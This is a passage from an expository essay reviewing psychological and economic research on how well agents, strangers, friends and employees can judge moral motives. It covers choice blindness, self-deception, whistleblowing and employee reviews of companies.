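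Nisbett and Wilson also drew on research by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in trouble when other bystanders are present. Latané and Darley asked their participants in every way they could think of whether the bystanders had affected them, and the participants kept saying no. People who only heard a description of the experiments also predicted that bystanders would make no difference. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when we explain our own behaviour, we often rely on the same everyday theories that an outsider would use. If so, an agent who says that he helped out of kindness may have no better evidence for this than we do.

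Early critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of their statistics were unsuitable. A reanalysis of one related study found that people had some access to what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but said their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

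*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study doesn't test introspection. According to the paper, sceptics confuse a decision with its causes, and introspection with later reasoning about the decision. A shopper may know that she compared the stockings and liked the last pair best, without knowing that its position made her like it. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much with motives. Someone who asks why a manager promoted her friend wants to know what made her think he was the better candidate, and introspection may not reveal that cause.

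### Choice blindness

In the stocking study, Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not that any particular shopper had given a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show this for individuals. They showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it. People often failed to notice the switch and explained a choice they had not made. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which psychologists had cited constantly but never turned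 into a programme of experiments.

People might know their moral views better than their taste in faces. To test this, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to fill in a questionnaire on a clipboard. Half rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. All participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

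The statements on the first page were on a slip of paper lightly glued to it. When a participant turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and uncovered versions of some statements with the opposite meaning. The experimenter then asked the participant to turn back, read out three answers and explain them. Two of the three statements were now reversed, so a person who had agreed that email surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

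Participants noticed only 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed issues, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. They accepted the rest, and 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. They missed reversals of strong opinions too, including almost a third of those where the original answer was at an end of the nine-point scale. The average undetected reversal moved an answer by 4.4 points.

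Three raters who did not know the original answers then judged the recorded explanations. They agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. The raters' judgements matched the reversed answers at least as closely as the unaltered ones, so there was no sign that people explained a false answer less convincingly than a true one. An observer therefore shouldn't take the fluency of an agent's account of their reasons as evidence that it is true.

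Participants who said they had strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice a reversal than anyone else. Politically active people noticed more reversals on news issues than on principles, which suggests that people are more likely to notice a reversal on a question they have argued about before.

One objection is that the participants noticed but were too polite to say so. Hall and colleagues answer that they made it easy to speak up, since anyone can claim to have misread a form, and that people seemed truly surprised when told about the trick. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews after the experiment with faces had also ruled out fear of saying something odd. Another objection is that an opinion someone can reverse within minutes was never real. Hall and colleagues reply that by this standard half the Swedish public would have no real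 views on the most visible moral disputes of the day, and most opinion surveys would be worthless. Their reply shows that the conclusion is unwelcome, but the conclusion may still be partly true.

People may also register more than they report. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found that people were less confident in their altered answers than in their real ones, even when they did not notice the alteration. An observer might therefore learn something by asking an agent both why he acted and how sure he is of that explanation.

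The larger problem is that it is unclear how far these experiments generalise. They show that people can invent reasons when given a false record of their own choice, but not that people do so when the record is true. Hall and colleagues also asked about people's opinions, not their motives for acting.

### When people do know how they chose

Participants did much better in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Each made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then reported how much each feature had counted. Morris and colleagues compared these reports with how much each feature had really counted, which they worked out from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a study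 of films, in which people had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

These figures include people who had decided by a single feature, which is easy to report. Without them, the correlations were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the features, such as whether they had taken shortcuts. Between a third and a half got this entirely right, compared with the one in six expected from guessing.

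Nisbett and Wilson would expect an outsider with the same information to identify what influenced a person's choices as well as that person could. Morris and colleagues therefore showed observers all of a participant's choices and paid them to work out what had influenced them. The observers were less accurate than the participants, with an average correlation 0.17 lower in the study of homes and 0.25 lower in the study of films, even though the participants were not paid for accuracy. So an agent's account can contain evidence about his reasons that a careful observer could not get from his conduct alone.

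This surprised decision researchers. Before seeing the results, 147 of them predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

The conditions were unusually favourable to self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and later gave them a list of features that might have mattered. They also asked about kitchens and film plots, which people have little reason to lie about. The shoppers with the stockings, by contrast, had to identify an influence none of them would have regarded as a reason.

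The two sets of results are compatible if people often know what they weighed but not why it seemed important. A manager who thought that promoting her friend would secure his vote on the board can probably report that thought, and if she denies it, she is lying. But if her friendship made his record look better to her, she may sincerely report that she weighed only the two candidates' records.

### Errors that flatter

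When people misjudge themselves on moral questions, they tend to do so in their own favour. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, compared what people said they would do with what they did. Some weeks before a charity flower sale at Cornell University, 83 per cent of students predicted that they would buy a flower. They thought that 56 per cent of their fellow students would, and 43 per cent did. In another study, students expected to give $2.44 of a $5 payment to charity and thought that others would give $1.83. The actual average was $1.53.

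In both studies, people predicted others' behavior more accurately than their own. They seem to have understood that people forget, run short of cash or lose interest, but did not apply this to themselves. This need not be self-deception. A student who sincerely intends to buy a flower may give that intention too much weight when predicting what she will do. She doesn't know other students' intentions, so she has to judge them by how people usually behave. Whatever the cause of the error, an observer who relies on her forecast will overestimate her generosity.

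Daniel Batson, whose experiments on empathy suggested that some helping is altruistic, also found evidence of moral hypocrisy, his term for wanting to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. Batson and colleagues (1997) asked students to divide two tasks between themselves and someone they would not meet. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered nothing. The other person would think the division was due to chance. Of 20 students, 16 gave themselves the better task, though only one of them said afterwards that this was the most moral thing to do.

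In a second study, the experimenters suggested that flipping a coin might be fair and provided one. Half of the 20 students flipped it. Nine of the ten who flipped it got the better task, as did nine of the ten who didn't. A fair coin would favour at least nine people out of ten only about one time in a hundred, so some of the students must have ignored the result or reinterpreted it. If about five of them won the toss, about four of the five who lost took the better task anyway. Yet the students who flipped the coin and took the better task rated their decision as more moral than those who took it without flipping did.

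These students may have deceived themselves, or they may have knowingly cheated and wanted the experimenter to think well of them. Batson and colleagues (1999) tried to tell which. They labelled the sides of the coin so that nobody could decide after the flip which side meant what, and most of those who flipped still took the better task. But when students made the decision in front of a mirror, half of those who flipped gave the better task to the other person, as expected with a fair coin. Batson interprets this as the mirror making it harder for students to avoid comparing their behaviour with their standards. That suggests the other students had been avoiding the comparison, although the mirror may also have made the students facing it feel watched. Only about ten students flipped a coin in some of these conditions, so the results are suggestive at best.

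People can misremember their own conduct in ways that help them think well of themselves. Ryan Carlson, Michel Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, had people divide money with strangers and later asked them how much they had given. Across five experiments with 3,190 participants, people tended to remember giving more than they had, even when they could earn money by remembering correctly. The error occurred mainly among those who had given less than they themselves considered fair.

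People who gave little probably remember giving more partly because they want to have been fairer. Carlson and colleagues found that the error disappeared when participants did not feel responsible for the unfair division. People who gave little also have more room to err upwards, since someone who gave nothing cannot remember giving less, but that would be true whether or not they felt responsible. An observer therefore can't fully rely on an agent's memory even for simple facts about what he did, especially when he has fallen short of his own standards.

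### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, which would explain why they are prone to self-deception even though false beliefs lead to bad decisions. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) sets out the theory in detail. A person who knows he is lying may give himself away by looking nervous or controlling himself too carefully. He also has to keep both the truth and the lie in mind, which is tiring. Someone who believes his own story avoids both problems, and if others discover that it was false, they are likely to punish him less than they would a liar.

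Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019) tested the theory in *Deception and self-deception*, which reports two experiments with 688 participants. Everyone first took a difficult test of reasoning. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn money if, in a short conversation, they convinced other people that they had done well. Before any conversations, all the participants privately stated how well they thought they had done. Those who expected to have to persuade someone were more overconfident.

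This is good evidence that the chance to profit from persuading others can change what people believe. Participants in both groups would have enjoyed thinking they were clever, so this pleasure alone doesn't explain the difference. Schwardmann and van der Weele also gave participants partly random feedback, which made some of them more confident by luck. These participants were more persuasive in conversation, as the theory predicts.

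Critics of the theory doubt that believing one's own lies brings much advantage, because lies are already hard to detect. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of many experiments and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths only about 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Von Hippel and Trivers respond that most of these experiments involve strangers with little at stake and no chance to ask questions, whereas our ancestors mostly lied to people who knew them well.

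Critics also point out that if the truth remains somewhere in the deceiver's mind, it could still show in his face, because people don't fully control their expressions. This is a strong objection to the idea that self-deceivers store the truth unconsciously, but a weaker one in the case of the manager who never formed a true belief because she searched the evidence selectively. Another objection is that the theory can explain away any evidence against it, because its supporters can treat every denial of self-deception as more self-deception. Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiments avoid this problem by comparing two randomly chosen groups. The theory would have failed if the groups had been equally confident.

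Even so, the experiments concern people's beliefs about how well they did on a test, and we can only infer whether they form beliefs about their own motives in the same way. The evolutionary part of the theory is also harder to test than the claim that incentives affect beliefs, but the claim about incentives matters more to an observer. An executive who has to persuade investors and employees that his company exists to do good has a reason to believe it himself, so his sincerity is weaker evidence of moral motives than that of someone with nobody to persuade.

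### Self-reports that predict conduct

People's answers to questionnaires about their own honesty predict cheating fairly well, so they can't be completely wrong about how honest they are. Honesty-Humility, the trait that predicted honest reports of private die rolls, is usually measured by asking people about themselves, for instance whether they would steal a fortune if they knew they would never be caught. In *Who lies?*, Daniel Heck and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 16 studies in which 5,002 people answered such questions and had a chance to cheat for money. The odds of cheating fell by nearly half with each unit increase in Honesty-Humility (odds ratio 0.53). For example, if 40 in 100 people at one level cheat, about 26 in 100 will do so one unit higher.

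This is consistent with Epley and Dunning's findings, because if everyone overstates their generosity by a similar amount, more generous people will still rate themselves higher than less generous people do. Self-reports may therefore be more useful for comparing people than for finding out how good any of them is.

The questionnaires are limited evidence of motive. A high score, like a steady record of good conduct, may come from dread of guilt instead of a moral motive. Most of the people Heck and colleagues studied also had little reason to exaggerate their honesty, whereas a job applicant or a politician would have much to gain from a good score. A selfish person can easily get one, because it is obvious which answers sound honest.

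### Asking better questions

The studies suggest that an observer should ask what an agent did before asking why. The manager can say whom she promoted over the last five years, which of them were friends and who else applied, and the observer can check her answers against the files. Carlson and colleagues' results give reason to check, particularly where the agent may be ashamed of what the files contain. But the observer has no files to check her reasons against, and choice blindness shows how easily people can give reasons for something they never chose.

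It is still worth asking agents for their reasons if the questions are specific. Morris and colleagues got accurate answers by asking soon after the choice and listing the factors that might have mattered. An observer could similarly ask the manager how much she considered each candidate's experience, popularity and usefulness to her. This lets her admit a selfish consideration without calling herself selfish. It won't uncover an influence she never noticed, so the observer should also compare her answer with her choices when the candidates were strangers to her.

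Epley and Dunning's results suggest predicting a person's future conduct by asking her what other people in the same position would do. A manager who says that most managers would favour a friend has probably predicted her own conduct better than one who promises never to do it.

The timing of the agent's account also matters. Schwardmann and van der Weele found that people's private beliefs shifted once they knew they would profit from persuading someone. Notes the manager wrote before anyone questioned the promotion are therefore better evidence than an explanation she prepares for a tribunal, provided she did not expect others to read the notes.

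Some popular ways of making people more truthful do not work. In an influential 2012 paper, researchers claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form rather than the bottom. The same researchers, working with others, failed to reproduce the effect in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found that data in one of its experiments were fabricated. Even if signing at the top had worked, it could only have discouraged lying. It would not have changed the report of a manager who had convinced herself that her friend was the best candidate, because she would have believed she was being honest.

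## What strangers, acquaintances and employees can report

Other people have less reason than the agent to flatter him, so an observer might learn more by asking them. The manager's colleagues can think well of themselves without believing that she promoted her friend on merit. But they can't examine her motives directly either, so they have to infer them from what they have seen and heard, and they make mistakes of their own.

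### How strangers judge mixed motives

When a good deed also benefits the person who does it, people sometimes think worse of him than if he had done no good at all. Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, told participants about a man who volunteers for several hours a week at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others at a coffee shop. On a nine-point scale of morality, they rated the shelter volunteer 4.75 on average and the coffee shop volunteer 5.62, a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. People who read both stories rated the two men about equally, so they did not seem to endorse the harsher judgement once they could compare.

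The harsher judgement can also affect what people are willing to do. In another experiment, 93 people imagined choosing someone to run a fundraising drive. Those who imagined heading a charity were willing to give up about $173,000 on average to avoid hiring a man who would take a share of the proceeds, compared with about $59,000 for those who imagined heading a company raising money from investors.

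Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated two of these experiments with 501 Americans and confirmed the results. In one, a shop owner who wanted good publicity either gave millions to a children's hospital or spent the money on advertising. People rated the donor 0.84 standard deviations lower than the advertiser. But when they read that the donor could have bought advertising, or that the advertiser could have given to charity, they preferred the donor. Newman and Cain, who had found the same reversal, think a selfish donor makes people imagine a purer one, while an advertiser doesn't make them think of charity at all.

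*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) proposes that people object when someone claims credit he has not earned. Hafenbrädl repeated the shelter experiment with 798 participants and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations between the shelter and the coffee shop. In two further versions, the man tells the woman at his interview that he is only there because he wants to date her. The gap then fell from 0.70 points to 0.02, mostly because people thought better of the man at the shelter. This suggests they had disliked his pretence more than his selfishness.

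In most of these stories the experimenters state the motive, so participants are judging how much blame it deserves, not misreading it. An observer who hears that everyone despises a company for profiting from its charity therefore learns little about why the company gave.

Newman and Cain's last experiment described a real campaign, without stating the company's motive, in which the clothing company Gap gave half the profits from some products to fight disease. People who read only about the donation rated Gap 7.12 out of nine for morality. People who also read that Gap kept the other half rated it 5.93, and people who read nothing about the campaign rated it 5.86. If we treat these ratings as judgements about motive, the drop is reasonable. A selfish company is nearly as likely as a moral one to run a profitable campaign, so the campaign should barely change an observer's opinion. But people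 who read about the profits also liked and trusted Gap less than people who read nothing about the campaign, which is harder to justify.

Strangers may also assume that the worst of someone's motives is the main one. In *The 'Worst Motive' Fallacy*, Walmsley and O'Madagain gave each of 323 people one of four stories in which someone has a good and a bad reason for the same act. In one, a politician plans to hire an unemployed engineer, partly because he needs work and partly so that he will send her opponent's supporters misleading messages about the election date. He refuses, so she can either hire him for ordinary work or hire a hacker who will send the messages.

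The worse people rated a motive compared with the other one, the more likely they were to expect her to act on it. They said they themselves would do the opposite. The main result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Walmsley and O'Madagain do not report a standard effect size.

The participants also may not have been making a mistake. The politician is fictional, so nobody can check what she would do. Most people who want to help an engineer would never consider tampering with an election, so her plan to do it is strong evidence about her. In another story, a man has to choose between buying his friend a present and robbing a pensioner. Someone who expects the worst of him may be reasoning well about the sort of person who plans robberies. The experiment would be more convincing if it used the mixed motives that observers usually face, such as a wish to help and a wish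 for promotion.

### Discounting public good deeds

People think less of a good deed if others can see it. *People are More Skeptical of Others’ Public Virtue Motivations than Their Own* (Law, Wylie and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies in which 2,511 participants considered generous acts, such as giving to charity or fixing someone's flat tyre, done either in public or anonymously. Some judged another person's act, and others predicted how people would judge them for the same act.

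In the first study, 457 people rated only how good the acts were, on a seven-point scale. When someone else gave to charity, the gift scored 6.25 if it was anonymous and 5.03 if it was public. People expected almost the same drop for their own gifts, from 6.19 to 5.07. The second study also asked about motives, and people expected their own to be judged more generously than they judged other people's. The third study, with 901 people, found the same for motives. But the difference disappeared in the fourth study, where 250 people judged both themselves and someone else.

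| Agreement that the person acted for reputation (1 to 7) | Private act | Public act |
|---|---|---|
| Second study: someone else's act | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Second study: one's own act, as others would see it | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Fourth study: someone else's act | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Fourth study: one's own act, as others would see it | 2.1 | 5.0 |

Suspicion depended far more on whether a deed was public than on who did it. In the second study, a public setting raised suspicion of another person by about 1.5 points, while people expected only about 0.3 points less suspicion for themselves. Some suspicion of public deeds is justified, because a selfish person gains more from being generous when people are watching. The studies can't show whether people are too suspicious, since the deeds were imaginary and had no true motive. They do show that people suspect others more than they expect to be suspected themselves.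 Before calling someone's public gift a bid for attention, an observer can correct for this by asking how she would expect others to explain the same gift if it were hers.

Games with real choices can show directly whether people overestimate how selfish others are. In *Beliefs about people's prosociality*, Molnár and Heintz had players choose either 700 units for themselves and 200 for a partner, or 600 for each. Participants estimated on average that 64 per cent of players would take the 700, but only 22 per cent did.

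People were less cynical when they had to act on their beliefs. Molnár and Heintz let the partners refuse whatever the player had chosen for them and take a fixed sum instead. A partner who doesn't mind risk and thinks both choices equally likely should accept any fixed sum above 400, which is halfway between 200 and 600, so the sums partners accepted showed how likely they thought a selfish choice was. By this measure they still expected too much selfishness, but less than when asked for an estimate. People who had chosen selfishly also expected more selfishness from others, so a cynical opinion of someone may be better evidence about the person who holds it than about the person being judged.

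People can be too optimistic about others as well as too cynical. The students in Epley and Dunning's flower sale overestimated how many of their fellow students would buy a flower. An observer who wants to correct a stranger's guess therefore needs to know how such guesses have compared with what people did in similar situations.

### Predicting whether a stranger will cooperate

Strangers predict someone's conduct better if they can talk to the person first. The best-known evidence comes from *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, 1993), in which 99 students met in groups of three for half an hour before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheat got $3 and the other player got nothing. Everyone knew during the conversation that the game was coming, so anyone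 who planned to cheat had a reason to seem trustworthy.

After talking for half an hour, the students predicted what each of the others would do. Players cheated in about 26 per cent of all cases, but in about 57 per cent of the cases where their partner had predicted it. The students were often wrong, but they had learned something about each other from talking, even though they had reason to mislead each other.

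In 2016, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with two by other researchers and three of their own. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that people predict cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that they predict it from someone who cheats. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are no better than chance.

| Experiment | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
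|---|---|---|
| Sparks and colleagues, first study | 0.90 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| Sparks and colleagues, second study | 2.19 | 1.03 to 4.64 |
| Sparks and colleagues, third study | 4.00 | 1.69 to 9.50 |
| Brosig (2002), reanalysed | 2.58 | 1.67 to 4.00 |
| All six experiments combined | 2.19 | 1.34 to 3.57 |

Sparks and colleagues found no sign of accuracy in their first study, which used groups of three or four people. They suggest that larger groups may give each pair too little time together. They then repeated the original experiment more closely and did find accuracy. The results differed more between experiments than chance would explain, so the combined figure is an average over conditions that nobody has fully identified. The figure also leaves out players who announced that they would cheat, whose partners always believed them.

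An odds ratio of 2.19 makes a prediction fairly weak evidence of what someone will do. Suppose people predict cooperation for 60 in 100 of those who will cheat. At this odds ratio, they will predict it for about 77 in 100 of those who will cooperate. A favourable prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 0.77/0.60, or about 1.3. An unfavourable prediction is somewhat more useful, because people make it about 1.7 times as often for those who will cheat as for those who will cooperate.

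Even a perfect prediction would not identify a motive. A student may cooperate because she wants her partner to have the money, because she promised to during the conversation, or because she expects to meet him on campus next week. Her partner can predict correctly without knowing which. In the third study by Sparks and colleagues, where predictions were most accurate, the players knew their decisions would be revealed. People may have predicted well by spotting who cared about their reputation, in which case their accuracy would be evidence of image concern.

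People also seem to predict less well when they don't know in advance what they will have to predict. Sparks and colleagues note that accuracy was lower in experiments where the game came as a surprise or where people saw a partner only on video. A customer chatting to a builder about the weather is in a poorer position to predict behaviour than Frank's students, who could ask each other outright whether they would cooperate.

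### Whether friends know better

Friends have watched a person for longer, and some evidence suggests that they predict her generosity better. Vernarelli (2016), in *Predicting Altruistic Behavior and Assessing Homophily*, gave $10 to each of 30 members of an American university sorority. Each woman decided in private how much to leave in an envelope for an unknown student outside the sorority, then predicted what each of the others had left. The 29 women who completed the task left an average of $3.97, though five left nothing and four left all $10.

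| How close the predictor felt to the woman | Correlation between prediction and gift |
|---|---|
| Least close | 0.12 |
| Moderately close | 0.16 |
| Closest | 0.34 |

If we sort the women into a more generous half and a less generous half, a correlation of 0.34 means that close friends would place about 67 in 100 women correctly. Distant acquaintances would place about 56 correctly, compared with 50 by random guessing.

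Projection could explain part of this apparent knowledge. A generous woman who expects everyone to be like her will be right about her generous friends without knowing anything about them. The women did assume others would give about as much as they had, especially women they knew less well. But Vernarelli found the predictions still correlated with the actual gifts after he allowed for this. Close friends in the sorority were not especially alike in generosity, so projection would not have helped them much in predicting each other's gifts.

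The earlier studies Vernarelli reviews conflict on whether friends can predict each other's choices. Pradel, Euler and Fetchenhauer (2009) had German schoolchildren predict how much their classmates would give away. Friends and children who disliked each other predicted better than chance, but children with no opinion of each other did not. Perhaps we pay attention to people we dislike as well as to people we like. Simpson and colleagues (2014) found that people could not predict their friends' choices better than chance. Vernarelli's own study is a better test in that it used real money and more private decisions, but it covers a single group of 29 women.

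None of these studies examined why people gave. Friends can still help with that question. A friend may know that a donor gave for years without telling anyone, or that she stopped when her employer stopped matching her gifts. Such facts are more useful than the friend's opinion that the donor is kind, because an observer can compare them with what each motive would have led the donor to do. But the friend may want to protect the donor, and mostly sees how she treats friends, whom she may treat much better than other people.

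### Whose motive a company's motive is

An observer who asks about a company's motive could mean the motives of the leaders who made a decision, the motives of the members who carry it out, or the aims built into its decision procedures. Those aims may differ from anything the company's leaders or members want.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how a group's judgments can differ from those of its members. Suppose a company's rules require it to recall a heater if the heater is dangerous and a recall would remove the danger. The company's three directors disagree.

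| | Is the heater dangerous? | Would a recall remove the danger? | Should the company recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bruno | Yes | No | No |
| Clare | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The directors reject the recall by two to one if they vote on it directly. If they instead vote on the two questions and apply the rules to the results, the company recalls the heater, although only Ana thinks it should. List and Pettit argue that a group must be able to depart from its members' majority opinions to hold consistent views over time. Like Goodin, they conclude that a well-organised group can be an agent.

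The same can happen with motives. Suppose all three directors care only about their bonuses and answer the safety questions honestly because the company dismisses anyone who doesn't. The company will then protect its customers, though nobody on the board wants them to be safe for their own sake. Kind people can also work for a company that pays them more for selling heaters to customers who don't need one. An observer who interviews these employees will hear sincere concern for customers but may still be wrong about what the company will do.

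Whether the recall rule amounts to a moral motive depends on why the company has it and what would make the company change it. If the owners adopted the rule because customers pay more for safe heaters, and will repeal it when customers stop paying more, safety is an instrumental goal. Safety is more plausibly an ultimate goal if the rule binds the owners even when it loses them money. A company may not be able to want something for its own sake the way a person can, but this matters more for deciding whether to praise the company than for predicting what it will do. A customer who wants to know whether the company will recall the next dangerous heater needs to know what the rules require, who can change them, and what those people want.

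These kinds of motive also call for different witnesses. A chief executive's assistant may know a lot about the executive's motives but nothing about what the engineers care about. A survey of engineers can establish what they care about, but not whether the board would listen to them. The most useful evidence about the procedures is often a document, such as a set of bylaws or a bonus scheme, along with an insider's account of how people apply it.

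### What employees know

Employees often see whether a company's leaders keep their word when customers and investors are not looking. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) compared the values companies advertise with what their employees report. Most of the large American companies in the study listed values on their websites, and about 70 per cent mentioned integrity or respect. These advertised values had no detectable relation to the companies' performance.

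Guiso and colleagues then used surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, a firm that ranks employers. Employees said how strongly they agreed that "management's actions match its words" and that management is "honest and ethical in its business practices". Companies where employees agreed more strongly tended to be more profitable and to have a higher market value relative to their assets.

We would expect this contrast between websites and employees if any company can easily list integrity among its values, but employees notice when it is missing. Still, a company's performance is an odd test of its managers' honesty. Employees at a thriving company may think well of their managers because business is good, and managers can more easily keep promises about pay and jobs when the company has money. Many of the companies were also competing for a place in a ranking of good employers, and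 their employees knew this and might have wanted them to win.

The first survey statement is not about moral motives, since a company that says it exists only to enrich its shareholders, and acts accordingly, is also matching its actions to its words. The second statement is closer, but a manager may be honest in business because she fears losing customers. An observer can therefore learn from employees' answers that a company's promises are more reliable than its rivals', but not why.

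Employees' reviews can also help predict misconduct. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Dennis Campbell and Ruidi Shang (2022) used the language of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people describe their employers anonymously, to estimate each company's risk of breaking the law. These estimates improved predictions of later violations, even when the predictions already took account of the company's size, industry, past violations, press coverage and average rating on the site. The estimates also predicted whistleblower complaints.

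The gain over the average rating means that employees reveal more in their descriptions than in their scores. Someone may give a company four stars because the pay is good and mention in passing that nobody checks the safety records. Still, the study tests only whether reviews predict violations that an agency discovered and penalised. A low estimate of risk suggests that a company obeys the law, but a selfish company will also do so when penalties are high enough.

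Some employees go further and expose wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of the cases that someone outside management brought to light, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, about 7 per cent.

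The absence of a whistleblower is weak evidence that a company is honest. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that only about one fraud in three is detected. They based this on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after which its former clients came under unusually close scrutiny. If employees expose 17 per cent of that third, they expose about six frauds in 100. A fraudulent company then has about a 94 per cent chance of having no whistleblower, and an honest company is certain to have none, so the likelihood ratio in favour of honesty is only about 1.06.

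### What distorts insider reports

A company that says it exists to do good attracts people who believe it, and those who stop believing are more likely to leave, so insiders are not a random sample of the people who know the company. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees think its leaders are sincere and 40 do not. During the next year, six of the believers and 20 of the doubters leave. The share of employees who think the leaders are sincere has risen from 60 to 73 per cent, though nobody has changed their mind, and 77 per cent of those who left are doubters. An observer will therefore get too favourable a picture from current employees alone and too harsh a one from former employees alone.

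Pay gives employees who stay a reason to keep quiet. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (2016) found that companies gave ordinary employees more stock options while they were misreporting their finances. Among these companies, those that gave more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. Employees with options lose money if a scandal lowers the share price, so the options could discourage reporting even if managers didn't mean them as a bribe, and the study doesn't prove that they did. The same concern applies to insiders' statements about the AI company Anthropic, because many of its employees own a stake in it.

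Owning shares can also influence what an employee believes. Like people who expect to have to persuade others, an employee whose savings depend on the company's good name has a reason to think the name is deserved, so she may praise its leaders without lying.

An employee who knows of wrongdoing may stay silent out of loyalty. In *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff* (2013), Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young asked some people to write about the value of fairness and others about the value of loyalty. Those who wrote about fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing afterwards. Loyalty is a moral concern for many people, so decent, devoted employees may reveal fewer of their company's faults in public than employees who don't care about their company.

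Fear is a more familiar reason for silence. In the frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, 82 per cent of the employees who came forward under their own names said the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Money can partly offset this fear. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of the money recovered. These rewards matter most in health care, where employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the rewards led to more baseless lawsuits.

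Some companies have employees sign non-disparagement agreements, in which they promise not to criticise the company. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign such an agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. OpenAI then said it had never taken back anyone's shares for this reason, and it released former employees from the promise.

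Such agreements make silence almost uninformative. Suppose 30% of people who leave a company with selfish leaders would criticise them in public, compared with 5% of those who leave a company with moral leaders. Silence from one former employee then favours moral leaders by a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. If an agreement reduces those figures to 3% and 1%, the ratio falls to 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. An observer who doesn't know that the company paid for the silence will treat it as stronger evidence of moral leaders than it is.

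Grievance distorts reports in the opposite direction. A dismissed employee may look back on every decision the company made as cynical. Ioana Marinescu and colleagues (2018), in *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews*, found that people who volunteered a review of their employer were more likely to give extreme ratings than people who were prompted to write one in return for access to the review site. But a report motivated by grievance can still be true, and a whistleblower who wants revenge may have emails that support it. His motive should lower an observer's confidence in his interpretation more than her confidence in a document she can check.

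An honest insider may also see only part of a company. In 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, wrote to its chairman, Kenneth Lay, to warn that its accounts might be fraudulent. She was right. The next year she told Congress that other executives had duped Lay. In 2006 a jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy, though a judge vacated the conviction because he had died before he could appeal. Watkins knew a lot about what the company had done, but she could not tell from its accounts what Lay knew or wanted.

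Most employees are less senior than Watkins was. An engineer who was there can report that a manager postponed a product after a safety test failed. If she adds that the chief executive's motive was concern for the public, she may only be repeating what the chief executive told the staff. An observer could then mistake the company's own account for independent evidence.

### Combining several reports

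Averaging many people's judgements removes some of their individual errors. In Vernarelli's sorority, one woman's predictions correlated with the real gifts at 0.18, but the average prediction of 28 women correlated at 0.42. The improvement would have been even larger if the women had made their mistakes independently.

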